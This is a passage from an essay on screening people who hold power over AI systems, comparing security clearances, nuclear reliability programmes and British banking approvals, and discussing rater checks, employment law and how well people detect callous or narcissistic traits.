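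The guidelines cover malevolent behaviour, mostly under psychological conditions. Manipulative, deceitful, exploitative or violent behaviour can disqualify a person even without a diagnosis, though the agency should ask a mental health professional for an opinion. Violent or disruptive conduct also counts under personal conduct. Callousness and sadism are not listed by name. An adjudicator could still refuse a callous person for exploiting colleagues, but only if somebody told the investigators about it, because official records seldom include mistreatment of subordinates that breaks no law.

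The checks that follow have the same weakness. Agencies used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five or ten years, and now rely more on automated searches of criminal, financial and other records. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent* page also lists directives on public social media posts and on what clearance holders must report about themselves. These methods are good at finding an arrest or a bankruptcy, but not at finding a manager who humiliates his staff in private.

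People who lose a clearance can see the reasons, as far as secrecy allows, and challenge them. Contractors' employees can have a hearing before an administrative judge under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992). But the agency makes the final decision, and the guidelines give no one the right to challenge it in court.

### People who handle nuclear weapons

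The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* goes further than a security clearance. It covers people who work with nuclear explosives or have access to the most dangerous quantities of nuclear material, and the department can add other posts where one person could do "unacceptable damage".

Candidates must already hold a high-level clearance. They take a psychological test, talk to a psychologist, and have a medical examination and drug and alcohol tests. Their supervisor reviews their behaviour and a security specialist reviews their file. As the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?* explains, a management official considers the results together and recommends whether to certify the person. The review, including the interview with the psychologist, is repeated every year, but the written psychological test is required only every third year.

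A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone has become unreliable must take them off nuclear duties at once, block their access and inform management within 24 hours. This removal is a precaution and not in itself a reason to stop the person's pay. A mistake therefore does limited harm, so supervisors can act on a fairly weak suspicion. If the site manager later revokes the certification, the person has 20 working days to ask for a hearing, where they can call and cross-examine witnesses. But they must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify reversing it, and the judge must resolve any doubt against them.

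Before adding a post to the programme, managers must consider whether stricter physical or administrative controls would make its inclusion unnecessary, and introduce them if practicable. AI companies could do the same. If no engineer acting alone could copy a model's weights, a company would have fewer engineers to vet. The programme also has a useful requirement that participants report worrying behaviour in one another.

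Supervisors in the programme watch for deceit, threats, aggression towards colleagues and uncontrolled anger, as well as debt, drinking and stress. This comes closer to screening for malevolence than most vetting does. But the regulation defines reliability as "an individual's ability to adhere to security and safety rules and regulations", and a callous person may follow rules very well. Hostility towards authority also counts against people, so an AI company that copied this criterion could exclude the dissenters it needs.

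The armed forces run a similar scheme, the Personnel Reliability Program. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), a certifying official reviews a nominee's clearance investigation, personnel file and health records, then interviews the nominee. Everyone selected is subject to drug tests, and people in certain command-and-control posts can face random polygraph tests. The President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42* adds that members must be US citizens and be reinvestigated every five years. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5210.42* (2012) states that refusal or removal is not a punishment. AI companies should adopt that principle, because people are more willing to report a colleague if the report won't ruin him.

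Schemes like this can become so laborious that people stop taking them seriously. In April 2013, a task force concluded that the Air Force's version "continues to be mired in bureaucratic excesses", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bottom Line*. *Defense Nuclear Enterprise*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, later found that the services had made changes to cut the paperwork. Schemes can also expire. Under the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a deregulation measure, the Human Reliability Program would lapse five years after July 2026 unless the department extended it. The department gave many of its other regulations only one year, so it evidently considers this one more important than most.

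### Senior bankers in Britain

Britain introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016, after regulators had struggled to hold any individual responsible for the financial crisis. Unlike the American schemes, it targets the people in charge.

A bank that wants to appoint a chief executive must first satisfy itself that the candidate is fit and proper, which means honest, competent and financially sound. It checks criminal records and gets references covering the past six years. It also writes a statement of what the candidate will be personally responsible for. The bank then applies to the regulators, who can interview the candidate and have three months to decide. They may approve, refuse or attach conditions. A candidate who disagrees can argue the case with the regulators and then take it to an independent tribunal. After the appointment, the bank must reassess the person's fitness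 at least once a year.

The references may be the most useful part for AI. In most industries, a former employer who fears a lawsuit confirms the dates of employment and little else, so a bully can leave quietly and start again elsewhere. British financial firms have to disclose breaches of conduct rules, and any disciplinary action that followed, in their references. Since September 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority's rules have explicitly treated serious bullying, harassment and violence towards colleagues as misconduct throughout most of the industry, not just in banks. Of the three schemes, this one may now have the clearest way to pass evidence of cruelty from one employer to the next.

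### Whether vetting prevents harm

There is little good evidence that any of these schemes works, partly because nobody can see what rejected candidates would have done. Nobody is known to have stolen an American nuclear weapon, but guards, locks and a rule that no one may be alone with the weapons could also explain this. In the British regulators' own evaluation in 2020, most firms reported that the new regime had improved behaviour, but firms have an incentive to tell their regulator that. A better test would be to check whether misconduct fell first in banks, which the regime covered almost four years before most other financial firms.

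Klaus Fuchs passed British security checks and worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos while spying for the Soviet Union. In 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission refused to restore the clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory. A review board had found him loyal but held his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb against him. In 2022, the Energy Secretary vacated the decision because the process had been flawed. Government vetting of AI researchers could fail in the same ways, by missing spies and by removing scientists who give unwelcome advice about a dangerous technology.

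In other cases, people saw warning signs but did not pass them on. Abrams, of Stanford University, describes an 18-year-old marine in the Personnel Reliability Program who killed himself in January 1989 while guarding a nuclear weapons base. For several weeks he had talked of suicide, hurt himself and claimed to be the reincarnation of a dead soldier, but nobody had made the report that would have removed him from the programme.

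Aaron Alexis, a contractor who killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, held a secret clearance. Police in Seattle had once arrested him for shooting out the tyres of a man's car. The background report given to the Navy mentioned the tyres but omitted that he had used a gun.

The closest parallel to AI is probably the case of Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory. The FBI concluded that he had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself in 2008 before any trial, and some scientists doubt that the evidence was conclusive. A panel led by a psychiatrist later found that the Army could have obtained his mental health records, and that they contained enough to disqualify him from a security clearance.

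Sharing information better might have prevented some of these deaths. But Alexis and the marine behaved strangely enough for strangers or colleagues to notice. A calm, callous person with the same access would give people much less to report, and might also be responsible for receiving the reports.

Vetting also can't stop a leader from misusing power after approval. In 2018, British regulators fined the chief executive of Barclays £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter to the bank. They found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but not that he was unfit for the post. The regime did allow the regulators to hold him personally responsible.

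### What AI companies have adopted so far

AI companies have published far more about how they protect model weights than about how they choose the people who work with them. A 2024 report on protecting weights from the research organisation RAND recommended programmes to detect insider threats, fewer people with access, and tighter controls on every copy of the weights. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it required two people to authorise access to weights. But its security standard did not require protection against sophisticated insiders, including staff with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. Vetting would need to catch a malevolent engineer in such a post.

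The clearest public commitment to vetting is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or alter the weights of their most capable models. Most of the leading Western developers signed it, though Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but signing gives companies a convenient way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights against theft by insiders and outsiders, but it does not require them to vet anyone.

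An ordinary background check covers identity, qualifications, past jobs and criminal convictions. It can expose a fraudster or someone working under a false name, but it reveals almost nothing about whether a person with a clean record enjoys frightening people.

Staff at any company who work on classified government projects also need a security clearance. This may be the most thorough vetting anyone in an AI company goes through, but it depends on access to government secrets rather than control over the company's AI. An engineer who adapts a chatbot for a military network may need a clearance, while the colleague who decides how to train the model may not.

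### Founders, directors and owners

Background checks on new employees miss some of the most powerful people in AI, because founders don't go through hiring. Rules that apply only to people with access to model weights have the same gap, since a chief executive can order a reckless release without touching the weights.

Government contracts close part of this gap. An American company needs its own clearance to hold classified material, and the person who runs it and the chair of its board must have personal clearances. Other directors usually don't need them if the company formally bars them from classified information. Officials examine the company's owners mainly for foreign control. If a founder were refused a clearance, the company might lose the contract or move the work to a separate subsidiary, but the founder would still run the company and control its models.

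British banking law reaches much further. Anyone who wants to acquire 10 per cent or more of a bank needs approval from the regulators, who consider the buyer's reputation as well as their finances. The regulators can suspend the voting rights of shares bought without permission. They must also approve chief executives and key directors, so the checks cover everyone at the top of an ordinary company. This works because a bank can't legally take deposits without a licence, which the regulators can withhold. Neither Britain nor the United States requires a comparable licence to train an advanced AI model.

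Even a licence might not help with the people who already run AI companies. When the Senior Managers Regime began, bankers already in equivalent posts could stay on without fresh approval. Politicians would be tempted to do the same for AI founders, because refusing to approve a founder could disrupt a company that governments and millions of customers depend on. A compromise would be to leave founders in place at first but require approval whenever they raised a large amount of money, took on a new role or increased their voting power.

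Government officials with power over AI companies often go through no vetting. The American clearance guidelines exclude the President, the Vice President, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and federal judges appointed by the President. British ministers do not go through security vetting either. There is a sound democratic reason for this, since an agency that could disqualify elected leaders could overrule the voters, and would be very dangerous if a malevolent person ran it. But it means that vetting becomes weaker as power increases. For example, the President can order the use of a nuclear warhead but does not have to see a psychologist every year, as a technician who maintains it does.

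### Which scheme suits which post

Each post needs a scheme that matches what its holder can do alone.

| Post | Most useful model | Who could run it | What might make people accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Approval as for senior bankers | A regulator or, until one exists, investigators who report to the board | A licence, or a condition set by large investors |
| Board director | The same, with compulsory references | The same | The same, and the directors' own liability |
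| Controlling shareholder | Approval of large stakes, as in banking | A regulator | Loss of voting rights without approval |
| Senior researcher | Yearly review, as in the nuclear programme, and independent checks of their work | A unit outside the research department | Government contracts, insurers |
| Person with access to weights | A background investigation, yearly review and a two-person rule | A specialist agency, with the company's security team | Security standards, government contracts |
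| Minister or official | Clearance for officials, public hearings for senior appointees | The civil service and the legislature | Law, or pressure from voters |
| Rater | Checks on the ratings themselves | The company's data team, including for contractors | Better training data |

People with access to model weights are the easiest group to vet, because there are few of them, the danger is easy to explain and the nuclear programme has a detailed procedure to follow. A company could start next month by checking references going back several years, searching court records and having staff agree that anyone's access can be suspended without loss of pay. It could leave out much of the nuclear programme's medical part, since drinking, for example, matters less when a second person has to approve every copy of a file than when someone handles explosives.

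For senior researchers, reviewing their work would probably help more than vetting them. Someone who wants to plant a secret loyalty in a model may have an excellent record, but independent reviewers might find it whatever the person's motive. Vetting the reviewers is still worthwhile, because one dishonest reviewer could undo the protection.

Chief executives are harder to vet because they control the budget. A board could commission outside investigators before appointing a chief executive or renewing their contract. The investigators should speak to former subordinates who no longer depend on the candidate, as well as to people the candidate suggests, and report directly to the independent directors. This would be weak in a company whose founder appoints those directors, so a large investor or a government customer would have to demand the investigation instead.

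A chief executive can use vetting run by the company against critics, while vetting run by the government gives politicians influence over who may work on the most powerful technology, as the Oppenheimer case suggests. An independent body, funded by all the leading companies and appointed by several different institutions, would be harder for one person to control. It could keep a shared file of confirmed misconduct. The body would need to give candidates its reasons, hear appeals and delete allegations that turned out to be false.

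Companies have some reason to resist intrusive vetting, because it drives away good researchers, and a company that acts alone may lose them to competitors that vet less. If companies adopted vetting jointly, most of this disadvantage would disappear. Althaus and Baumann suggest that candidates for very influential positions also have an incentive to be vetted, because they want to show that others can trust them. An honest chief executive could volunteer for a thorough investigation, and a rival who refused one would then look suspicious. This only works if the investigation is hard to fool, since otherwise a skilled manipulator would readily volunteer too.

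### Raters who train models

Althaus and Baumann's proposal to screen people whose feedback trains AI would be hard to carry out when the work involves hundreds or thousands of people. Many of them are contractors who work for an outside firm for a few weeks, and a security clearance investigation would cost far more than most of them earn.

Developers already select raters, but mostly for skill and agreement. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and chose them partly by how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were harmful and which answers were better. This would tend to exclude raters who openly preferred cruel answers, but also people who disagreed with the researchers for good reasons. If the researchers had vindictive tendencies, it would select raters who shared them.

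A company can check the ratings for malevolence without judging anyone's personality. It can mix in test questions with clear answers, such as a choice between comforting a distressed user and mocking them, and look more closely at anyone who keeps choosing the mockery. A malevolent rater could avoid detection by rating kindly, but then they would do no harm. The test questions can miss a rater who answers them well and gives spiteful judgements only on some narrow subject, such as how to treat a particular ethnic group. To catch that, the company needs to compare raters subject by subject.

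Using several raters for each answer also helps. Suppose 3 per cent of raters are spiteful, three raters judge each answer independently, and the majority decides. Spiteful raters would form the majority on only about 0.26 per cent of answers (3 × 0.03² × 0.97 + 0.03³). The protection disappears if the raters influence one another or share the same hatred, so companies should recruit raters from different places.

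Personal vetting makes more sense for the few people who write the instructions that all raters follow, or the principles an AI system uses to judge other systems' answers. One spiteful sentence in those instructions or principles could affect every rating, so a company should vet the people who write them more like senior researchers than like raters.

### What the law allows

The Americans with Disabilities Act limits when a company can use psychological tests, because it bars employers from requiring a medical examination before they make a job offer. Federal guidance treats a psychological test as medical if it is designed to reveal a mental disorder, but not if it only measures traits such as honesty. Employers can easily break this rule by accident. In 2005, a federal appeals court ruled that a chain of rental shops had broken the law by giving a clinical questionnaire to staff who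 wanted promotion to management, even though the company said it was only interested in their personalities.

A questionnaire about dark traits could therefore be legal at the interview stage if it avoided anything like diagnosis. Using the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised would be much riskier legally. Brain scans and startle tests would probably count as medical too, because they use medical equipment or measure bodily reactions. So before a job offer, the law is strictest about the methods that candidates would find hardest to fake.

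Once an employer has made a conditional offer, it can require a medical examination if everyone entering the same kind of job takes it. If the employer then rejects someone because of a disability, it must show that the reason was related to the job and necessary for the business. It must meet a similar standard before it can test existing staff at all. The safest approach for a private company is to define a small group of posts, make conditional offers for them, and give every new entrant the same assessment.

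The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to use lie detectors on applicants or staff. It exempts governments and some contractors on national security work, and permits certain tests after a theft or similar loss. The ban also covers other devices used to judge honesty, so it would probably apply to a brain scan meant to detect lying. It is less clear whether it would apply to a scan that measured reactions to other people's pain. The ban does not cover written honesty tests. Employers who buy a background report from an outside firm also need the candidate's written permission. Before rejecting a candidate because of the report, they must provide a copy so that the candidate can correct mistakes.

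European data protection law, in force since May 2018, also restricts the simpler method of checking someone's past. An employer can process criminal records only where EU or national law permits it, and health data, including psychiatric data, have special protection. A candidate's consent is usually a poor legal basis, because someone who wants the job isn't really free to refuse. People have a right, with some exceptions, not to have a computer alone make decisions that seriously affect them, so a company could not normally let a language model reject candidates for malevolence unless a person properly reviewed each case.

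Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work from faces, voices or other bodily data, except for medical or safety reasons. Software that tracked a candidate's pupils for signs of pleasure at pictures of suffering would probably break this rule, unless regulators read the safety exception very broadly. Software that analysed only the words of an interview would not fall under the ban, but the Act classes AI used to select job candidates as high-risk. Makers and users of such AI will have to meet requirements on documentation, accuracy and human oversight from December 2027, after a postponement.

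Most of these employment rules protect employees and applicants, and outside directors and large shareholders are often neither. Data protection law still covers them, but an investor about to put billions of dollars into a company can ask its founder to agree to a long investigation that the company could not easily impose on a junior engineer.

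## Teaching people to recognise malevolent traits

Vetting works only if the people around a candidate notice bad behaviour and tell investigators about it. Althaus and Baumann wanted to raise awareness of malevolent traits among the public, politicians and researchers, and *What is malevolence?* proposes more education on detecting and responding to them. A short course might teach that dark traits are a matter of degree, that charm is weak evidence of good character, and that someone sincerely devoted to a cause can still be callous. The people who could use these lessons see different sides of a leader.

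| Group | What they usually see | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Prepared presentations, a few hours a month | Refuse to appoint a chief executive, or dismiss one |
| Hiring managers | An interview and chosen referees | Reject a candidate, or call other referees |
| Investors | A sales pitch and the accounts | Withhold money or attach conditions |
| Staff | Daily behaviour, including towards juniors | Complain, refuse or resign |
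| Journalists | Documents and whatever sources tell them | Publish |
| Voters | Speeches, advertisements and news reports | Vote for someone else |

Staff see the most but have the least power to act alone, while directors and investors generally have more power but see less. Awareness helps only if people notice the signs, judge them correctly, learn that others have reached the same judgement, and act on it. If five of a company's seven directors privately distrust the chief executive, but each thinks she is the only one, he may keep his job for years.

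### Judging strangers

People are poor at recognising callousness in strangers. In *General trust impedes perception of self-reported primary psychopathy in thin slices* (2018), Manson, Gervais and Bryant showed 108 students 90-second videos of three-way conversations between other students who didn't know each other. The 105 students on screen had rated themselves on a psychopathy questionnaire. When viewers could hear the conversation, they rated a student only about 0.1 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation the student scored higher on the callous, manipulative side of psychopathy. Viewers who watched without sound, or with the words filtered out, could not detect callousness at all.

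A correlation of 0.1 helps only a little. If a viewer watched 1,000 candidates, 30 of them malevolent, and picked out the 118 who seemed worst, they would catch about 5 of the 30, compared with 3 or 4 if they picked at random.

The viewers also tended to judge people too harshly. Their ratings were more than a standard deviation above the students' ratings of themselves, though part of that gap may be because the students rated themselves too favourably. The viewers rated White and part-White students as more psychopathic than the others, although the two groups' own scores did not clearly differ. A course that encouraged people to act on such impressions could therefore increase prejudice as well as vigilance.

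Viewers often disagreed. When they could hear the conversation, differences between viewers accounted for more than twice as much of the variation in callousness ratings as differences between the people on screen. Averaging the ratings of very many viewers would remove most of this noise and might raise the correlation to about 0.3. That would still be too low to judge an individual by, but it suggests that a group that pools its judgements can do better than any one member.

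Studies using photographs have had more encouraging results, but mostly because of how researchers prepare the images. Masui, Yoshizumi and Nakajima (2024), in *Men with high dark triad personality traits can accurately infer dark triad*, blended photographs of Japanese people with similar dark triad scores into composite faces. The 170 participants could judge dark traits from the women's faces but not from the men's. Blending averages out the peculiarities of individual faces, which makes the task much easier than judging a real person. *Detection of Psychopathic Traits in Emotional Faces* also questions an earlier study of this kind because it used faces of students who differed little in psychopathy.

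People are hardly better than chance at detecting lies. In 2006 Bond and DePaulo pooled the judgements of more than 24,000 people, who were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 47 per cent of lies and disbelieved 39 per cent of true statements. In *The Dark Triad and the PID-5 Maladaptive Personality Traits*, 207 people were right 50.4 per cent of the time. Those with more psychopathic traits were more confident but no more accurate.

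It would be useful to know who is good at recognising malevolent traits. *What is malevolence?* suggests that kind people may be worse at it because they assume that others resemble them. Manson and colleagues found some support for this, since viewers who generally trusted people were less accurate about the most psychopathic students. But empathic viewers were no more accurate than others, and were less accurate with silent videos. Evidence that schemers are better at recognising other schemers is mixed at best. In the Japanese study, men with more dark traits were better at judging other men's Machiavellianism, while women with more dark traits were worse at judging men.

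### Charm that wears off

Narcissists pose a different problem, because people often like them at first. In *Why are narcissists so charming at first sight?*, Back, Schmukle and Egloff (2010) asked 73 new psychology students to introduce themselves briefly and rate one another. The more narcissistic students were more popular. Entitlement and a readiness to exploit others attracted people most, although these are the parts of narcissism that do the most harm in the long run.

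People may like narcissists partly because they mistake narcissism for healthy confidence. *Misperceiving grandiose narcissism as self-esteem* (Giacomin and Jordan, 2018) reports four studies in which students judged strangers from photographs. The students credited narcissists with high self-esteem and liked them more for it, even though people can often tell that someone is narcissistic. The extra liking disappeared when the researchers drew attention to the narcissism. This is some of the best evidence that awareness might help, but the students had no reason to defend the strangers they judged, whereas an investor who has already put money into a founder's company has a reason to defend the founder.

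Narcissists' charm tends to fade. Macmillan Learning's *Do Narcissists—or "Nice Guys"—Finish Last?* describes a study by Delroy Paulhus in which small teams met seven times. Members thought well of the narcissists among them at first, but badly by the end. Marius Leckelt and colleagues later found a similar decline. *From Spark to Strain?* explains the change by distinguishing admiration (winning attention through charm) from rivalry (putting other people down). A narcissist who is new to a group can rely on charm alone until someone outshines him.

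Teammates may notice some faults almost at once. *Narcissism in Action* studied teams solving timed puzzles in escape rooms. At the first rating, teammates saw people high in narcissistic admiration as more confident, but also more arrogant and less hard-working. Later, teammates also saw these people as less empathic, with a correlation of −0.36. People high in narcissistic admiration also overestimated how much their teammates liked them.

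A useful lesson for hiring managers and investors is to give less weight to their first impression of a candidate and more to the accounts of people who have worked with the candidate for a long time. They can do this without being good at reading faces, but they have to believe a stranger's complaint over their own pleasant impression, which most people find hard. Colleagues' accounts may also miss callous people with plenty of self-control. There is no good evidence that such people become unpopular the way narcissists do, and those who don't need applause have less reason to brag or belittle rivals.

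### Statesmen who misjudged dictators

Experience with powerful people doesn't seem to be enough to teach someone to recognise malevolent traits. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long. In a remark that Althaus and Baumann quote, Churchill mocked him for it but added, "I don't think that I am wrong about Stalin". Truman had the impression that Stalin would keep his agreements. Politicians may say such things to hold an alliance together, so these quotations are weaker evidence than they seem. But Sartre, H. G. Wells, Heidegger and many other intellectuals praised authoritarian leaders without having an alliance to protect.

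These examples show that clever people can be badly wrong, but not how often. A fair count would also include cases where people distrusted a minor politician who turned out to be harmless.

Some people thought Hitler, Stalin and Mao obviously malevolent, while others saw them as almost messianic. When opinion is this divided, the signs do not become shared knowledge even if many people notice them, because each critic also meets admirers and may begin to doubt his own judgement. Anyone facing such a split should ask what each side bases its view on, and give less weight to people who have seen the leader only from a distance or who depend on him.

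### What training might achieve

*What is malevolence?* leaves open whether people can learn to detect dark traits, and whether some people are good enough at it to be called "character superforecasters". The closest well-studied skill is lie detection. In 2016, Hauch and colleagues pooled 30 studies of lie-detection training. Training improved recognition of lies by about 0.42 standard deviations, but barely changed recognition of true statements. Courses that taught people to analyse what a speaker said worked better than courses on gestures and tone of voice.

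This is a modest success, because the trained people caught more liars without disbelieving many more honest speakers. But even a trained judge would screen candidates poorly. If accuracy varies between people by about 15 percentage points, training would raise the share of lies people recognise from 47 to about 53 per cent, and they would still disbelieve about 39 per cent of true statements. Someone who judged character equally well would suspect 16 of the 30 malevolent candidates in the example and 378 of the 970 others.

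Some training does harm. In 1999 Kassin and Fong taught students to look for the supposed signs of lying that American police interrogators learn, such as slouching or avoiding eye contact. The trained students were less accurate but more confident than untrained ones. Later work by Meissner and Kassin suggested that training and experience mostly made people more likely to call a suspect a liar.

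A course can therefore look effective when it has taught nothing except suspicion. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(share of guilty people suspected) − *z*(share of innocent people suspected)

where *z* converts a percentage into the matching position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. Suppose people suspect 40 per cent of malevolent colleagues and 20 per cent of harmless ones before a course. Their *d′* is −0.25 − (−0.84), or 0.59. Afterwards they suspect 60 per cent of the malevolent colleagues, which sounds like a great improvement, but also 37 per cent of the harmless ones. Their *d′* is still 0.59, so they are no better at telling the two groups apart.

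Something like this may have happened with online games that teach people to spot manipulative news. Early studies reported that players became better at recognising false headlines. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the data in 2023 and found that players had mainly become more doubtful of all headlines, including true ones.

Any trial of training people to recognise dark traits should report false accusations as well as correct identifications. Researchers could record managers in ordinary meetings and collect confidential ratings from people who used to work under them. Trained and untrained directors would then judge the recordings, and do so again after six months, since people forget most courses quickly. A second trial could give directors a file of references and complaints instead of a recording. Judging by research on lie detection, training would probably help more with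 the file, because directors can compare and check the statements in it.

### When people see the traits and like them

People who recognise malevolent traits in a leader may still choose that leader. Most people don't seem to want such a leader in the abstract. In an experiment by Nai, Maier and Vranić (2021), American participants generally disliked an invented candidate when he was described as having dark traits, but participants who had such traits themselves were much more favourable. Smith, Proulx and Haddock (2025), in *What narcissists look like and why it's important*, found a similar pattern with faces that volunteers had built up from their idea of a narcissist. Other people mostly disliked these faces, but they saw a vain-looking face as more competent and attractive than a selfish-looking one. Narcissistic viewers liked the vain-looking face more than other viewers did.

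Evidence from real elections is less reassuring. In 2022 Alessandro Nai, a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam, combined voter surveys with experts' ratings of the candidates' personalities. Voters with populist attitudes, who tend to see politics as a struggle between decent people and a corrupt elite, liked candidates with dark traits more than other voters did. Althaus and Baumann cite an earlier study by Nai and Toros in which experts gave politicians with autocratic tendencies markedly higher dark triad scores than other politicians, though many of these autocrats had won a majority of votes. Both results could be exaggerated, because experts may dislike populists and autocrats for political reasons and rate their characters more harshly.

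Hard times may also make people want a harsher leader. In 2017, Kakkar and Sivanathan found in data from 69 countries that economic uncertainty was associated with greater support for dominant leaders. A dominant leader isn't necessarily malevolent, but voters who want someone to frighten their enemies may like a candidate more after being warned that the candidate is ruthless.

Party loyalty is probably a bigger obstacle than any taste for cruelty among voters. Graham and Svolik estimated in 2020 that only about 3.5 per cent of American voters would punish a candidate for undemocratic behaviour if doing so meant abandoning their own party or preferred policies. If most voters overlook conduct they can see, teaching them to recognise hidden traits is unlikely to change many votes, though a few could decide a very close election.

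Boards have their own reasons to prefer bold leaders. The sociologist Rakesh Khurana argued in *Searching for a Corporate Savior* (2002) that directors of struggling American companies looked for charismatic outsiders and overestimated what these leaders could do. In a 2021 study of 172 Italian chief executives, Rovelli and Curnis found that the more narcissistic ones had reached the top job faster. The study included only people who had become chief executives, so it doesn't cover narcissists who failed on the way up. Zhu and Chen found in 2015 that when large American companies had narcissistic chief executives, their new directors tended to be narcissistic too, or to have served under similar chief executives. A board chosen this way may recognise the traits but consider them normal.

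Education can help directors who haven't noticed a leader's malevolent traits, or who know about them but underestimate the harm. For example, directors can learn that pooled studies find narcissistic leaders no more effective overall than others. Education does little about directors who recognise the harm but expect it to fall on someone else. An investor may profit from a reckless founder for years before the public suffers any harm, so rules and liability are more likely to change that investor's behaviour.

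### Labels as weapons

The public is already very aware of narcissism. By December 2023, TikTok videos tagged #narcissist had more than 12 billion views, according to Smith and colleagues. Many people now use the word for a former partner or a disliked boss, but there is little sign that this awareness has made anyone better at choosing leaders.

Politics makes the problem worse. Althaus and Baumann think people are too eager to see malevolence in their opponents and too slow to see it on their own side. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 72 per cent of Republicans said Democrats were more immoral than other Americans, and 63 per cent of Democrats said the same of Republicans. If each party calls every leader of the other a psychopath, the accusation is equally likely whether it is true or false, so listeners can't tell a well-founded warning from the rest.

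Rivals inside a company could also misuse the label. A manipulative executive who has taken the course knows which words will alarm the board, and may accuse a critic of narcissism before the critic can complain about him. The board therefore can't assume that the person who explains the theory best is telling the truth.

*What is malevolence?* argues that demonising people with dark traits makes them harder to detect. If calling someone malevolent means he is beyond redemption, decent people will hesitate even to consider that the label might fit someone they know. Someone who thinks in degrees can estimate a 30 per cent chance that a colleague has worrying traits and take sensible precautions without condemning him. Fear of the label may also lead everyone to hide their selfish motives from others and themselves, so that ordinary ambition passes for idealism.

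The essay also argues for compassion, because nobody chooses the genes or the childhood that contribute to such traits, and some people who have them feel ashamed. A respectful therapist may help some of them behave better. The essay still supports removing dangerous people from power, and warns against assuming that they can change just because they want to. Some manipulative people report having fooled even their therapists.

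Avoiding stigma is hard to combine with the strong norms against malevolent leaders that Althaus and Baumann want, because it is difficult to have a strong norm against a trait without stigmatising the people who have it. The best answer is probably to limit the norm to who may hold a post. A board can refuse someone control over AI without condemning him as a person. It is doubtful that the public would make this distinction, because people readily blame others for cruelty.

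### The rule against diagnosing public figures

American psychiatrists learnt from the 1964 presidential election that labels can be used as weapons. That year the magazine *Fact* asked all 12,356 psychiatrists in the country whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, was psychologically fit for office. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said that he wasn't, 657 said that he was, and 571 said that they didn't know enough to answer. Some diagnosed him without ever having met him. Goldwater lost the election, sued for libel and won $75,001.

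The American Psychiatric Association's 1973 rule, known as the Goldwater rule, bars psychiatrists from judging public figures they have not examined. Even a psychiatrist who has examined the person needs permission to speak. In 2017 the association's ethics committee interpreted the rule to cover any professional comment on a public figure's behaviour or speech, even without a diagnosis.

Critics object that the rule silences the people who know most, while journalists and political rivals can say whatever they like. Some psychiatrists also say they have a duty to warn the public about a dangerous leader. In 2018 the psychologists Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam argued that the rule relies on an outdated faith in interviews. For many personality traits, they wrote, long records of behaviour and reports from people who know the person can be at least as informative as an interview.

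The critics are probably right about interviews, since a skilled liar can manipulate an interview more easily than a thirty-year record. But better evidence would not stop experts from being partisan, and many experts in the *Fact* survey answered a question they had no good way to answer. The rule also obstructs public education less than it might seem to. Psychiatrists can still explain what narcissism is, how manipulators avoid detection and why charm misleads people, as long as they don't apply any of it to a named politician, and journalists can still report what the politician has done.

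### Teaching conduct instead of traits

An alternative is to teach people which actions should worry them, without assessing personality. For a chief executive, worrying actions might include lying to the board, punishing staff who raise concerns, telling different people incompatible stories, and weakening the body meant to supervise him.

| | Teaching traits | Teaching conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Typical claim | "He is a narcissist" | "He told the board that the safety tests were finished, and they weren't" |
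| How to check it | Expert judgement, often disputed | Documents and witnesses |
| How the accused can answer | By trying to prove what he is like | By showing that the claim is false, or was an honest mistake |
| Harmful leaders it misses | Fanatics and careless people with ordinary personalities | Patient people who have done nothing wrong yet |
| Main danger | Slander and prejudice | Treating each incident as an isolated lapse |

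Judging leaders by their conduct rather than their traits has clear advantages for directors and staff. They don't need to know why a chief executive lied to the board to decide that someone who does that can't run a company building dangerous technology. The same standard applies to friends and opponents, and it covers leaders who do harm out of fanaticism or panic. It also protects blunt managers, whom a course on dark traits might teach people to suspect.

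The main weakness of a list of forbidden acts is that it gives no warning until the first one happens, which could be too late if that act is seizing control of an AI system. *What is malevolence?* asks whether malevolent people might behave well until they have enough power to stop pretending. A course on traits probably wouldn't help people spot someone like that either, because people judge callousness poorly.

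Knowledge of traits is more useful for interpreting conduct that people have already noticed. For example, a director who knows about skilled manipulators will ask whether someone's tearful apologies for lying have ever changed anything, while a director who has never heard of them may accept each apology and trust the liar again. This suggests teaching everybody what conduct to look for, and adding some psychology for the few people who investigate complaints or choose leaders.

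Reports of conduct are also easier to combine than impressions. Suppose 3 per cent of chief executives are malevolent, and that a malevolent one is five times as likely as any other to deceive a director about something important. A director who knows of one such deception should put the chance that the chief executive is malevolent at about 13 per cent, which hardly seems enough to justify a confrontation. If three directors each know of a different deception and share what they know, the chance rises to about 79 per cent. This assumes that the three incidents are independent. The chance would be much lower if all three reports came from one misunderstanding or one hostile source. Directors can find that out by checking dates and documents, which they couldn't do if they had only impressions to share.

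## Reporting, removing and constraining leaders already in place

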